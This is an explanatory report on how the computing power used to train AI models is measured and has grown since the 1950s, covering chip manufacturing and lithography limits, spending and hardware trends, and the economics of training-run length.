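# Growth in the computing power used to train AI, and whether chip lithography will limit it

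## What is training compute, and how is an AI chip made?

Modern AI models are neural networks, mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. A computer runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Nearly all of the work is addition and multiplication. Each of these operations is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

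Researchers track training compute because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and because it allows comparisons between models built decades apart. The arithmetic runs on specialised chips. Only a few companies can make the best ones, and all of them depend on lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon with light. How fast training compute can keep growing therefore depends partly on chip factories and their machines.

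### Measuring training compute

FLOP is an amount and FLOP/s is a speed, much as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. A developer who knows how fast its chips ran and for how long can multiply the two:

**training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training**

The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, under which some obligations depend on how much compute a developer used. Peak FLOP/s is the chip's theoretical maximum speed. Utilisation is the fraction of that maximum the chips reach in practice. It is always well below one because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips across the network, and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the research group's database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical for a large training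 run.

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, makes a good example because Meta published so much about it. According to Epoch AI, training took 72 days on about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s (a one followed by fifteen zeros) when it works with 16-bit numbers. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reported utilisation of 38–43%. Seventy-two days is about 6.2 million seconds, so:

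16,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s × 0.4 × 6,200,000 s ≈ 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

A second method counts the model's arithmetic without reference to the hardware. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, the network does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce its output, then about twice as much work to calculate the adjustments. That makes six FLOP per parameter per token. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, and 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion is 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which matches Meta's figure. A third estimate uses the 30.84 million H100-hours that Meta lists for the model, somewhat more than 16,000 chips could supply in 72 days. At the same speed and utilisation, those hours come to 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The highest of the three results is about 17% above the lowest, and the Commission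 accepts estimates within 30%.

The peak speed to use for an H100 training on 16-bit numbers is NVIDIA's figure of 989 trillion FLOP/s. The specification sheet lists 1,979 trillion, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half of the multiplications. Ordinary training does not use sparsity. The same chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. Both the Commission and Epoch AI count an 8-bit operation and a 16-bit operation as one FLOP each, so a developer that switches to shorter numbers can record more training compute without buying more chips.

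Sources also differ on what to include in the total. Epoch AI has a separate column for fine-tuning, the later and usually smaller rounds of training that adapt a finished model. The Commission includes fine-tuning for the most powerful class of models, along with the compute used to generate any training data that the developer keeps private. If a developer generates 100 examples and uses only the best ten, all 100 count. The Commission excludes failed experiments, safety tests and answering users' questions after release, all of which also require chips.

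Few developers disclose as much as Meta did. Epoch AI sorts its estimates of training compute into three grades. The 90% confidence range is about a factor of 3 either way for the best estimates, 10 for the middle grade and 31 for the most speculative. Its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 is in the last group because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Errors of this size matter less here than in most statistics because training compute has grown by many factors of ten.

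### Growth rates, doubling times and orders of magnitude

Training compute grows by multiplication, so people describe its growth in several interchangeable ways. One is the factor per year: "4x a year" means four times as much each year as the year before. Another is the doubling time. A third is the order of magnitude, a factor of ten. If *g* is the growth factor per year, then

doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log *g*

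orders of magnitude per year = log<sub>10</sub> *g*

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 20.5 months | 0.18 | 5.7 years |
| 2x | 12 months | 0.30 | 3.3 years |
| 3x | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 2.1 years |
| 4x | 6 months | 0.60 | 1.7 years |
| 5x | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 1.4 years |

Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. Over five years, a quantity that doubles every 12 months grows 32-fold, while one that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold. On a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis is a factor of ten, steady doubling appears as a straight line and a slowdown as a bend.

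Epoch AI, for example, projected that training runs of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 5,000 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, an increase of 3.7 orders of magnitude, or a little over 12 doublings. At 4x a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the recent trend, that increase would take about six years, from mid-2024 to mid-2030.

Because the terms of the compute formula are multiplied together, their growth factors multiply too. If a developer uses twice as many chips each year, the chips are 1.4 times as fast as the previous year's, and training runs last 1.2 times as long, its training compute grows by 2 × 1.4 × 1.2, or about 3.4x a year. Adding the percentages (100, 40 and 20) would give only 2.6x. Orders of magnitude can be added (0.30 + 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.53), so they are a convenient unit for dividing growth among its causes.

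### From wafer to data centre

The companies whose names appear on AI chips mostly do not make them. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon are the largest designers. Like most chip designers they leave production to a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs, and for the most advanced processors that nearly always means TSMC in Taiwan. Epoch AI attributes to TSMC the vast majority of the world's capacity at the 3 nm and 5 nm process nodes, the generations of manufacturing that current AI chips use. (The names are labels. No part of a 3 nm chip has to measure three nanometres.)

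Production starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li), a guide from the Dutch equipment maker ASML, describes the cycle that follows. One machine deposits a thin film of material on the wafer, and another coats it with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light strikes it. In the lithography machine, light passes through or bounces off a mask, which works like a stencil of the circuit pattern, and lenses or mirrors shrink the pattern and focus it on the resist. Developing then washes away the resist where the light fell (or, with some resists, where it did not), and etching removes the uncovered material underneath. To help form transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, a beam of ions changes how parts of the silicon conduct electricity. The factory then strips off the remaining resist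 and begins the next layer.

A modern chip goes through this cycle dozens of times. Patel, the founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, says in the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that a 3 nm wafer needs about 70 masks. About 20 layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the finest details. Older and cheaper deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print the rest. Each layer has to line up with the one below to within a few nanometres. Patel estimates that lithography accounts for about 30% of the cost of an advanced processor, and Li notes that it determines how small the transistors can be.

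The lithography machine prints a pattern in a rectangle of at most 26 by 33 mm, then moves the wafer and prints the pattern again until the wafer is covered. That rectangle sets the maximum size of a die, the piece of silicon that becomes one chip. When the last layer is done, a diamond saw cuts the dies apart. A wafer can yield thousands of small, simple chips. AI processors are among the largest dies made, so a wafer yields only a few dozen of them, minus any with fatal defects.

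A bare processor die is little use for AI, because it can do arithmetic much faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers. Manufacturers therefore place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside it. An H100 carries 80 gigabytes of HBM, which can deliver 3.35 trillion bytes per second. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the processor and memory into one unit using an advanced packaging method called CoWoS. In Epoch AI's model of the supply chain, manufacturers use the processor wafer about 12 weeks before the finished chip is sold, and packaging and memory about eight weeks before.

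The last step is to install the chips in a cluster. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a cluster with eight H100s in each server and two servers in each rack. A network connects 192 racks into a pod of 3,072 chips, and eight pods in one building form the full cluster of about 24,000 chips. Training Llama 3.1 405B used up to 16,384 of them. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI estimates that the total, including supporting hardware and cooling, was about 1,700 watts per chip, or 27 megawatts for the whole run.

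ASML makes the lithography machines used to produce AI chips, and it is the only company that makes the most advanced ones, according to *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026). TSMC and Samsung both buy from ASML, so a shortage of its machines would affect every AI chip designer.

### Two ways lithography could limit AI hardware

The first is a resolution limit. The wavelength of the light and the quality of the optics determine the smallest feature a machine can print, a relation ASML calls the Rayleigh criterion. If engineers can't reduce that size further, designers can't fit more transistors on each die by making them smaller. In the compute formula, this would hold back the peak FLOP/s of each chip but not the number of chips, since factories could keep printing as many of the existing kind as customers would pay for.

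A capacity limit instead restricts the number of chips, however good each one is. Every wafer needs a certain number of exposures, and a lithography machine can complete only so many per hour, so the world's stock of machines sets a maximum number of wafers per year. That maximum rises as ASML ships more machines each year, so a capacity limit is more likely to slow growth than to stop it.

Events in 2026 show that a shortage of lithography machines can limit chip production even while their resolution is improving. On 14 October, ASML said that its supply would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028 (Sterling and Vifflin, *ASML will be unable to meet AI-driven customer demand in 2027, 2028*, 2026). It had already planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and by another 30% in 2028. An investor quoted in Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*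 (2026) called ASML "the bottleneck". Meanwhile, Samsung and TSMC had just announced that by 2028 they would begin mass production with High-NA EUV machines, which collect a wider cone of light and print finer detail than the standard EUV model. Orders can make a shortage look larger than it is, since buyers who expect to wait may ask for more than they need. But ASML now requires sizeable down payments, which make over-ordering expensive.

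Conversely, features could stop shrinking at their present size while ASML kept adding machines. New chips would then get faster only through better design, and the number of chips could keep rising as long as buyers had the money and electricity to run them.

The resolution limit and the capacity limit are separate, but chipmakers can trade one against the other. If a layer needs finer detail than one exposure can give, a factory can print it in two or more exposures, a technique called multi-patterning. This gets around the resolution limit but takes extra machine time on every wafer, and machine time is scarce when capacity is limited. A machine with better resolution can print in one exposure what used to take two, which frees time for other wafers.

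## How fast has training compute grown since the 1950s?

Training compute doubled about every 21 months from the early 1950s until about 2010, and since then it has doubled about every five or six months. Researchers calculate these rates by selecting AI systems from the published record, estimating the FLOP used to train each one, and fitting a trend. The result depends heavily on which systems they select. Estimates of the recent doubling time published between 2018 and 2022 ranged from 3.4 months to more than two years.

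### The record from 1952 to 2022

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 "milestone" systems published over 70 years. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, report experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also needed some mark of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations or use in a notable product. Citations take years to build up, so the researchers used their own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards. They counted only the compute used in each system's final training run, because papers often leave out earlier trial runs.

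They then plotted the logarithm of each system's training compute against its publication date and fitted straight lines (log-linear regression). The slope of each line gives the doubling time. To see how uncertain the slopes were, they repeated the fits on 1,000 random resamples of the systems, each time multiplying every compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two. The ranges in this table contain the middle 95% of the results.

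| Period | Systems | Doubling time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all models | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022, without the "large-scale" models | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Late 2015 to 2022, "large-scale" models only | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The fitted line for training compute in the early period rises from about 30,000 FLOP in 1952 to 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> in 2010, or 9.8 orders of magnitude in 58 years. Training compute for ordinary models then grew by another 7.7 orders of magnitude in 12 years. The early rate roughly matches Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The faster rate came with deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, which researchers increasingly trained on graphics processors (GPUs).

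Only 19 systems support the early figure, but the two ranges are so far apart that the acceleration is not in doubt. Its start date is less certain. Many accounts begin the deep learning era in 2012 with AlexNet, a network that beat earlier image-recognition methods by a wide margin. Sevilla and colleagues preferred 2010, because by then several groups were already training large networks on GPUs. The choice hardly affects the growth rate. When they fitted all models together, including large ones, the doubling time was 5.6 months from 2010 and 5.7 months from 2012. It varied somewhat more between fields, at 4.8 months for language systems and 6.0 for vision. Game-playing systems were too scattered to show a trend.

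The "large-scale" group is the least certain part of the study. It begins in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and includes GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. These systems used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the existing trend predicted. The researchers first picked them out by eye, then looked for a numerical rule that would reproduce the selection. They settled on models whose compute, on a logarithmic scale, was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems of about the same date.

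A dozen or so borderline models, including OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, could reasonably be counted as large-scale. When the researchers loosened the cut-off to 0.54, the large-scale group grew from 20 models to 32 and its doubling time rose from 10.3 months to 11.6, so the result does not depend much on where the line falls. This does not show that large-scale models are a separate population, because any cut-off would produce a group of large models. The ranges for large-scale and ordinary models also overlap, and the researchers warned that the slower growth of the large ones might be noise.

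### Why earlier studies disagreed

Amodei and Hernandez started the modern debate in 2018 with OpenAI's *AI and Compute*. Their analysis covered 15 relatively well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate how much. AlexNet, the first in the series, trained for five to six days on two GPUs, using about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, used about 300,000 times more. This growth corresponds to a doubling time of 3.4 months, or more than a tenfold increase each year.

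A year later, Sastry and colleagues used ten older papers to extend the series backwards in an addendum to the same OpenAI analysis. They found a doubling time of about two years from 1959 to 2012, within the range that Sevilla and colleagues later calculated for the early period. The booms and "winters" (periods when funding dried up) that historians of AI usually describe had little visible effect on the compute trend. The older estimates are rough because many papers left out details of the computers used. Sastry and colleagues aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

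Growth then seemed to stop. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added several newer models to OpenAI's chart and found that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which was three years older. Returning to OpenAI's trend line would have required training a model with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, which Lyzhov estimated would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

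Much of this disagreement comes from one system, AlphaGo Zero. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*, AlphaGo Zero and its sibling AlphaGo Master used over ten times as much compute as any model before them, and language models took two years to reach the same scale. The trend was very steep in OpenAI's original series, which ended at this peak, and almost flat in Lyzhov's comparison, which began there.

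To test the effect of the period, Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own, larger dataset to the years from AlexNet to the end of 2017. Training compute across all 31 systems from those years doubled every 3.7 months, with a range of 2.8 to 6.2. OpenAI's small sample had therefore given about the right rate for those years, but OpenAI was wrong to expect that rate to last. From the end of 2017 to early 2022, the same method gave a doubling time of 4.5 months, so growth slowed but does not appear to have stalled.

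The doubling times for the two halves were 3.7 and 4.5 months, but the doubling time for the whole period was 5.7 months. This is because the two fitted lines do not meet. The line for the earlier years, pulled up by the AlphaGo family, ends at about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, and the line for the later years starts at about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. A single line through both halves has to be flatter than either line, so its doubling time is longer.

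Both forecasts were wrong, because training compute kept growing but much more slowly than doubling every 3.4 months. One hundred times GPT-3's compute is about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Had OpenAI's trend continued, a model would have used that much by the spring of 2021. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 came close in March 2023 and that Google's Gemini Ultra passed it that December.

### Typical models and the largest models

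The biggest training runs matter more than the average published model for judging whether chip production can keep up. One way to follow them is to count only systems that set a new compute record. Among these, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 19.9 months before 2009, 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016, and 7.5 months from 2016 to 2022, excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero from the last period. They advised against relying on such figures. Each of the later two rests on fewer than ten models, and one project that used unusually large amounts of compute can change the estimated growth rate.

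Epoch AI's 2024 *Training compute of frontier AI models* had about three times as many compute estimates and took a middle course, tracking models that were among the ten largest to date when they came out. This keeps the focus on the frontier while giving any single model less influence. The doubling times below are calculated from Epoch AI's reported growth rates.

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
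|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 5.9 months |
| Ten largest to date | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 5.0 months |
| Ten largest to date, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | After 2018 | 4.2x | 5.8 months |
| Ten largest to date, with AlphaGo Master and Zero | After 2018 | 3.3x | 7.0 months |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 3.7 months |
| Ten largest language models to date | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 5.2 months |

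The 9.5x figure for language models is the most likely to mislead. Language models were small in 2017 compared with the largest systems in other fields, and developers scaled them up quickly once they proved useful. By about 2020 they had caught up with the frontier, and after that they could grow only as fast as the frontier did.

Growth in training compute for the largest models slowed around 2018, with or without the AlphaGo systems included. Because of this slowdown, growth rates measured over the whole period since 2010 overstate how fast compute for these models grew in the later years. Epoch AI tentatively suggested that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so researchers could scale up rapidly until they needed large, purpose-built clusters.

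Epoch AI checked its growth rates by projecting forward from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2020. The largest model would have reached 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by December 2023 at 4x a year, or 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> at 5x. Gemini Ultra, released that month, used an estimated 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. This is a weaker test than a real forecast, because the growth rates came partly from models released after GPT-3. A forecaster in mid-2020 would have had to choose between 3.2x a year, the rate for notable models, and 6.9x, the rate for frontier models. Over three and a half years, those rates give predictions that differ by a factor of about 15.

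The most recent figures are close to the middle of that range. *Trends in AI*, a set of Epoch AI charts last updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence range of 4x to 6x. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, with a range of 4.6 to 6 months. Among the five largest models at any time, the total increase is about 10,000-fold. Epoch AI's projection for 2030 uses 4x a year, the slightly slower growth rate for frontier models of all kinds since 2018.

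### Estimating compute that companies do not disclose

Most of the systems in the early datasets came from academic papers. The largest models now come from companies that publish very little about how they trained them, so anyone extending the trend has to work from indirect evidence. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* sorts its figures by what they are based on, with separate categories for hardware, cost and test scores.

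Hardware is usually the best evidence of training compute. An analyst who knows roughly how many chips a company used, and for how long, can estimate the compute with the formula from the previous section. But these inputs can be imprecise. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI assumed a cluster of between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s.

Training compute can be estimated from a stated cost instead of a chip count. If a company says that a model cost $30 million to train, and an H100 costs $2 an hour, the money would buy 15 million chip-hours, or about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list from mid-2025, bases its estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a remark that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". The resulting estimate ranges from 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a factor of nine.

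Where even that is missing, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. For each of several standard tests, it takes models whose training compute is known and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It uses each curve to convert the undisclosed model's score into a compute estimate, then takes the median across the tests. To test this method, it hid the true figure for one known model at a time and tried to recover it. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, the estimate was 4.6 times too high.

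The method tends to go out of date because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. A curve fitted to older models will therefore overestimate the training compute of a newer one. The method also fails for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Part of their performance comes from compute used after training, and Epoch AI does not use test scores to estimate their training compute.

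Two methods of estimating a model's training compute can give quite different answers. Epoch AI used test scores to estimate that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. *Slowdown After 2028*, an analysis published on an online forum, assumed about 100,000 H100s and arrived at roughly 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, nearly five times as much. That gap equals almost a year of growth at 5x a year. It would seriously distort a comparison of two models released a few months apart, but it only modestly changes the annual growth rate calculated over the 10,000-fold increase since 2020.

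### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI based its estimate of 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> on public statements about the training time and hardware, and considers it one of its more precise estimates. Its largest estimate for any training run is about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, for Grok 4, released in July 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from the same year, may have used 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, but that number is speculative.

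There is less evidence for 2026. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) estimates that the year's largest pretraining runs used about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Nesov thinks Anthropic's Mythos 5 was probably one of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may have been another. Nesov, an independent writer, inferred this from the hardware the companies likely had, and neither company has confirmed it.

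From GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest known training run grew about 1,700-fold, or 4.3x a year. If Nesov's figure is right and the run it refers to came about six years after GPT-3, growth averaged about 4x a year over the whole period. Both rates are at the lower end of Epoch AI's range of 4x to 6x a year. Steady growth of 5x a year from GPT-3 would have led to a run of nearly 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by mid-2026, more than three times Nesov's figure.

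Secrecy may explain some of that shortfall. xAI's models top the list partly because Musk and the company have talked about their hardware, and a rival could have trained a larger model without outsiders being able to estimate its compute. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues had already listed undisclosed models as one possible reason that compute grew more slowly in their large-scale group. The gap between the largest training run and the largest known one has probably widened since then.

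### What counts as training after reinforcement learning

Training a language model has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns it into a useful product. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that, until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training.

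That changed around September 2024 with the first reasoning models. Their developers used much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Epoch AI estimated, from limited data, that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer could match a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

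Until GPT-5, OpenAI increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributed this mainly to time pressure. Reinforcement learning on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and more specially prepared problems than OpenAI had time for, so the company concentrated on a smaller model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the largest training runs kept growing at about 5x a year, but most of the best-performing models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

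Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing the compute for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to equal it in eight months. After that, scaling reinforcement learning further would mean scaling total training compute, so growth would have to slow to the rate that the supply of chips and money allowed. Nesov's estimate for 2026, if correct, suggests that pretraining compute has also started growing again.

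Reinforcement learning also makes the total harder to calculate. The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token works when a model reads a fixed text once. In reinforcement learning, the model writes much of its own training material, discards some of it, and may make several attempts at one problem. Companies rarely publish how many tokens this involved. Counting chip-hours only partly solves this. Nesov points out that memory speed limits how fast a large model can generate text, so the processors spend more of their time waiting. An analyst who assumes the utilisation of an ordinary pretraining run will therefore overestimate the FLOP.

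The AlphaGo systems raised a similar difficulty years earlier. Epoch AI left them out of its preferred trend because most of their compute had gone into playing games to generate data, which was unusual at the time. Reasoning models do something comparable when they practise on millions of problems, but they now make up the frontier, so the trend can't leave them out.

A developer can also use a large model to write training examples for a small one. Counting only the small model's own training run may give a modest total, while adding the large model's training makes the small model appear to have used more compute than the large one. The European Commission's guidelines fall between these two counts, including the compute used to generate the examples. Epoch AI counts only the final training run when comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5, and leaves open whether a larger model's training should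 be added.

That count also leaves out experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, including final training runs. GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, despite its smaller training run. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, told the news site Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that companies were putting a lot of their compute into experiments to learn which training methods work best. A developer's demand for chips can therefore rise even when a new model takes less compute to train than the one before it.

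## How much of the growth came from spending, longer training and better chips?

Since 2018, developers have increased the training compute of the largest models about 4.2x a year by using more chips, running them for longer and buying faster ones. Nearly three-quarters of that growth came from spending on more chips and longer training runs.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

In *Training compute growth is driven by larger clusters, longer training, and better hardware*, Epoch AI took the ten largest models to date at each point since 2018 and fitted a separate exponential trend to each factor. It repeated the fits on 500 random resamples of the models, and the ranges in this table contain the middle 80% of the results.

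| Factor | Growth per year | Range | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 40% |
| Length of training | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 33% |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 27% |

Each factor's share is its portion of the total growth, measured in orders of magnitude. The number of chips grew 1.69x a year, which is 0.23 orders of magnitude out of a total of 0.56 for all three factors. After six years at these rates, a developer would be using 23 times as many chips, each about eight times as fast, and running them for 13 times as long. Chips became faster partly because transistors shrank and partly because designs improved.

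Multiplying the three growth rates gives 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI measured directly. The figures differ because some developers disclose how many chips they used but not for how long, or the reverse, so each rate was estimated from a different set of models. Among models with data for all three factors, the product grew 4.3x a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the direct measurement.

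Utilisation, the other term in the compute formula, probably contributed little. Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models, which suggested that utilisation grew 1.1x a year and accounted for about 7% of the total growth in compute. It left utilisation out because the sample was small and the trend was slight.

The ranges for chips and training time overlap, so their order is likely but not certain. The estimates also depend on which models are included. Using the five largest models instead of the ten largest raises the share due to the number of chips to 48%. Starting the series in 2017 raises the growth in speed per chip from 1.4x to 1.6x a year.

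### The same growth in dollars

Training compute also equals the cost of a training run multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising 3.5x a year and that the price-performance of AI chips has improved 1.49x a year since 2023. Together, these imply growth of 5.2x a year, close to the 5x annual growth in training compute for frontier language models. Measured in orders of magnitude, rising costs account for about three-quarters of the growth. The number of chips and training time together account for a similar share, as expected, because the cost of a run depends mainly on how many chips it uses and for how long.

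The close match is partly luck, because the three numbers do not cover the same years. The 5x figure starts in 2020 and the 1.49x figure in 2023, while Epoch AI's charts give no starting date for the 3.5x. An earlier and better documented estimate of cost growth is much lower. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence range of 2.0x to 2.9x.

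If spending grew 2.4x a year, it accounts for about 60% of the growth in compute since 2018. Each dollar would then have bought about 1.7x as many FLOP each year as the year before, a faster improvement than Epoch AI's central estimates for chips alone. Higher utilisation and lower-precision arithmetic could explain some of the difference.

The cost of a training run can also be measured in several ways. Cottier and colleagues amortised the hardware, which means they charged each run only for the part of the cluster's working life it used. Epoch AI estimates on this basis that Llama 3.1 405B cost about $50 million to train, in 2023 dollars. Buying the 16,000 H100s it was trained on would have cost roughly $450 million at the 2024 price of about $28,000 each, excluding servers, networking and buildings. Doubling the length of a run doubles its amortised cost but does not change the cluster's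 purchase price.

Two models in Epoch AI's list provide a rough check. GPT-3 cost $2 million to train in 2020 and Grok 4 cost $500 million in 2025, an increase of about 2.9x a year. Training compute grew 4.3x a year between the two models, so a dollar bought about 1.5x as much compute each year as the year before. The 2.9x rate falls between the two estimates, and spending again accounts for about three-quarters of the growth, though two models with rounded costs are not enough to show which trend is right.

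### What a dollar of chips buys

The 1.49x figure covers the whole market for AI chips, while the cost estimates are for a few very large training runs. Epoch AI calculated the 1.49x figure by dividing the total peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. The 90% confidence range is 1.36x to 1.66x a year. The price excludes servers and electricity, and chips make up only about half the cost of a large training run.

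The performance measure also multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones scores the same for both, so switching to 8-bit training raises a developer's FLOP per dollar but not this index.

The performance per dollar of AI chips rose only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, because most buyers still chose H100s and the price of an H100 fell slowly. It went from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which made up almost 80% of spending by the end of 2025. The GB300, the newer of the two main Blackwell models, gave 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100.

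Prices reflect market power as well as technology. Google's TPU v6e scored nearly six times as high as an H100 on the same measure, but Epoch AI priced the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the H100's price includes Nvidia's large profit margin. Price-performance can therefore improve without technical progress if margins fall, or get worse while chips improve. Something like the second happened to renters in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% that year by May, as demand grew faster than supply.

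### Why training runs cannot keep getting longer

The training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, based on data for 38 models. Epoch expects this growth to stop once runs last around nine months. Longer runs are technically possible, but a developer could get a better model by the same date if it started later with better chips and methods.

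Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked this out for a developer with a fixed budget and a fixed deadline. Starting early leaves more time to train. Starting late means that each dollar buys more computing power. If the developer buys its chips at time *S* and must finish by time *T*, then

**compute by the deadline = H<sub>0</sub>e<sup>gS</sup> × (T − S)**

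where H<sub>0</sub> is today's price-performance and *g* is its rate of improvement, compounded continuously. Each month of delay raises the first term and shrinks the second. The product is largest when *T − S* = 1/*g*, so the best length for a run is the time that price-performance takes to improve by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7.

Price-performance alone sets a very loose limit on training time, with the best run lasting about 3.6 years at the 2022 estimate of *g* = 0.281. Progress in algorithms makes the best run much shorter, because a run already under way may be stuck with the method it started with. Epoch AI later estimated that algorithms improve 3x a year and price-performance 1.35x. Together that is about 4x a year, or *g* = 1.4, so the best run would last 1/1.4 of a year, or 8.6 months. The 90% confidence range is 6.1 to 14.2 months, wide mainly because the rate of algorithmic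 progress could be anywhere from 2x to 6x a year.

If frontier training runs keep getting longer at the current rate, they would reach the limit in May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Runs could still get longer after that, with only a small loss at first. Under the same formula, a 12-month run gets about 6% less out of the budget than an 8.6-month one, and a 17-month run gets 26% less.

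Developers do not plan this way, according to *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, which compared the 2022 model with data on 95 training runs. The chips used were on average two and a half years old and delivered about half the FLOP/s per dollar available at the time. Longer runs also got far more compute per dollar than shorter ones, which would not happen if developers had already chosen the most economical length. Researchers in the online community of EleutherAI, an open research group, said that new chips and algorithms are too hard to predict to schedule training around them.

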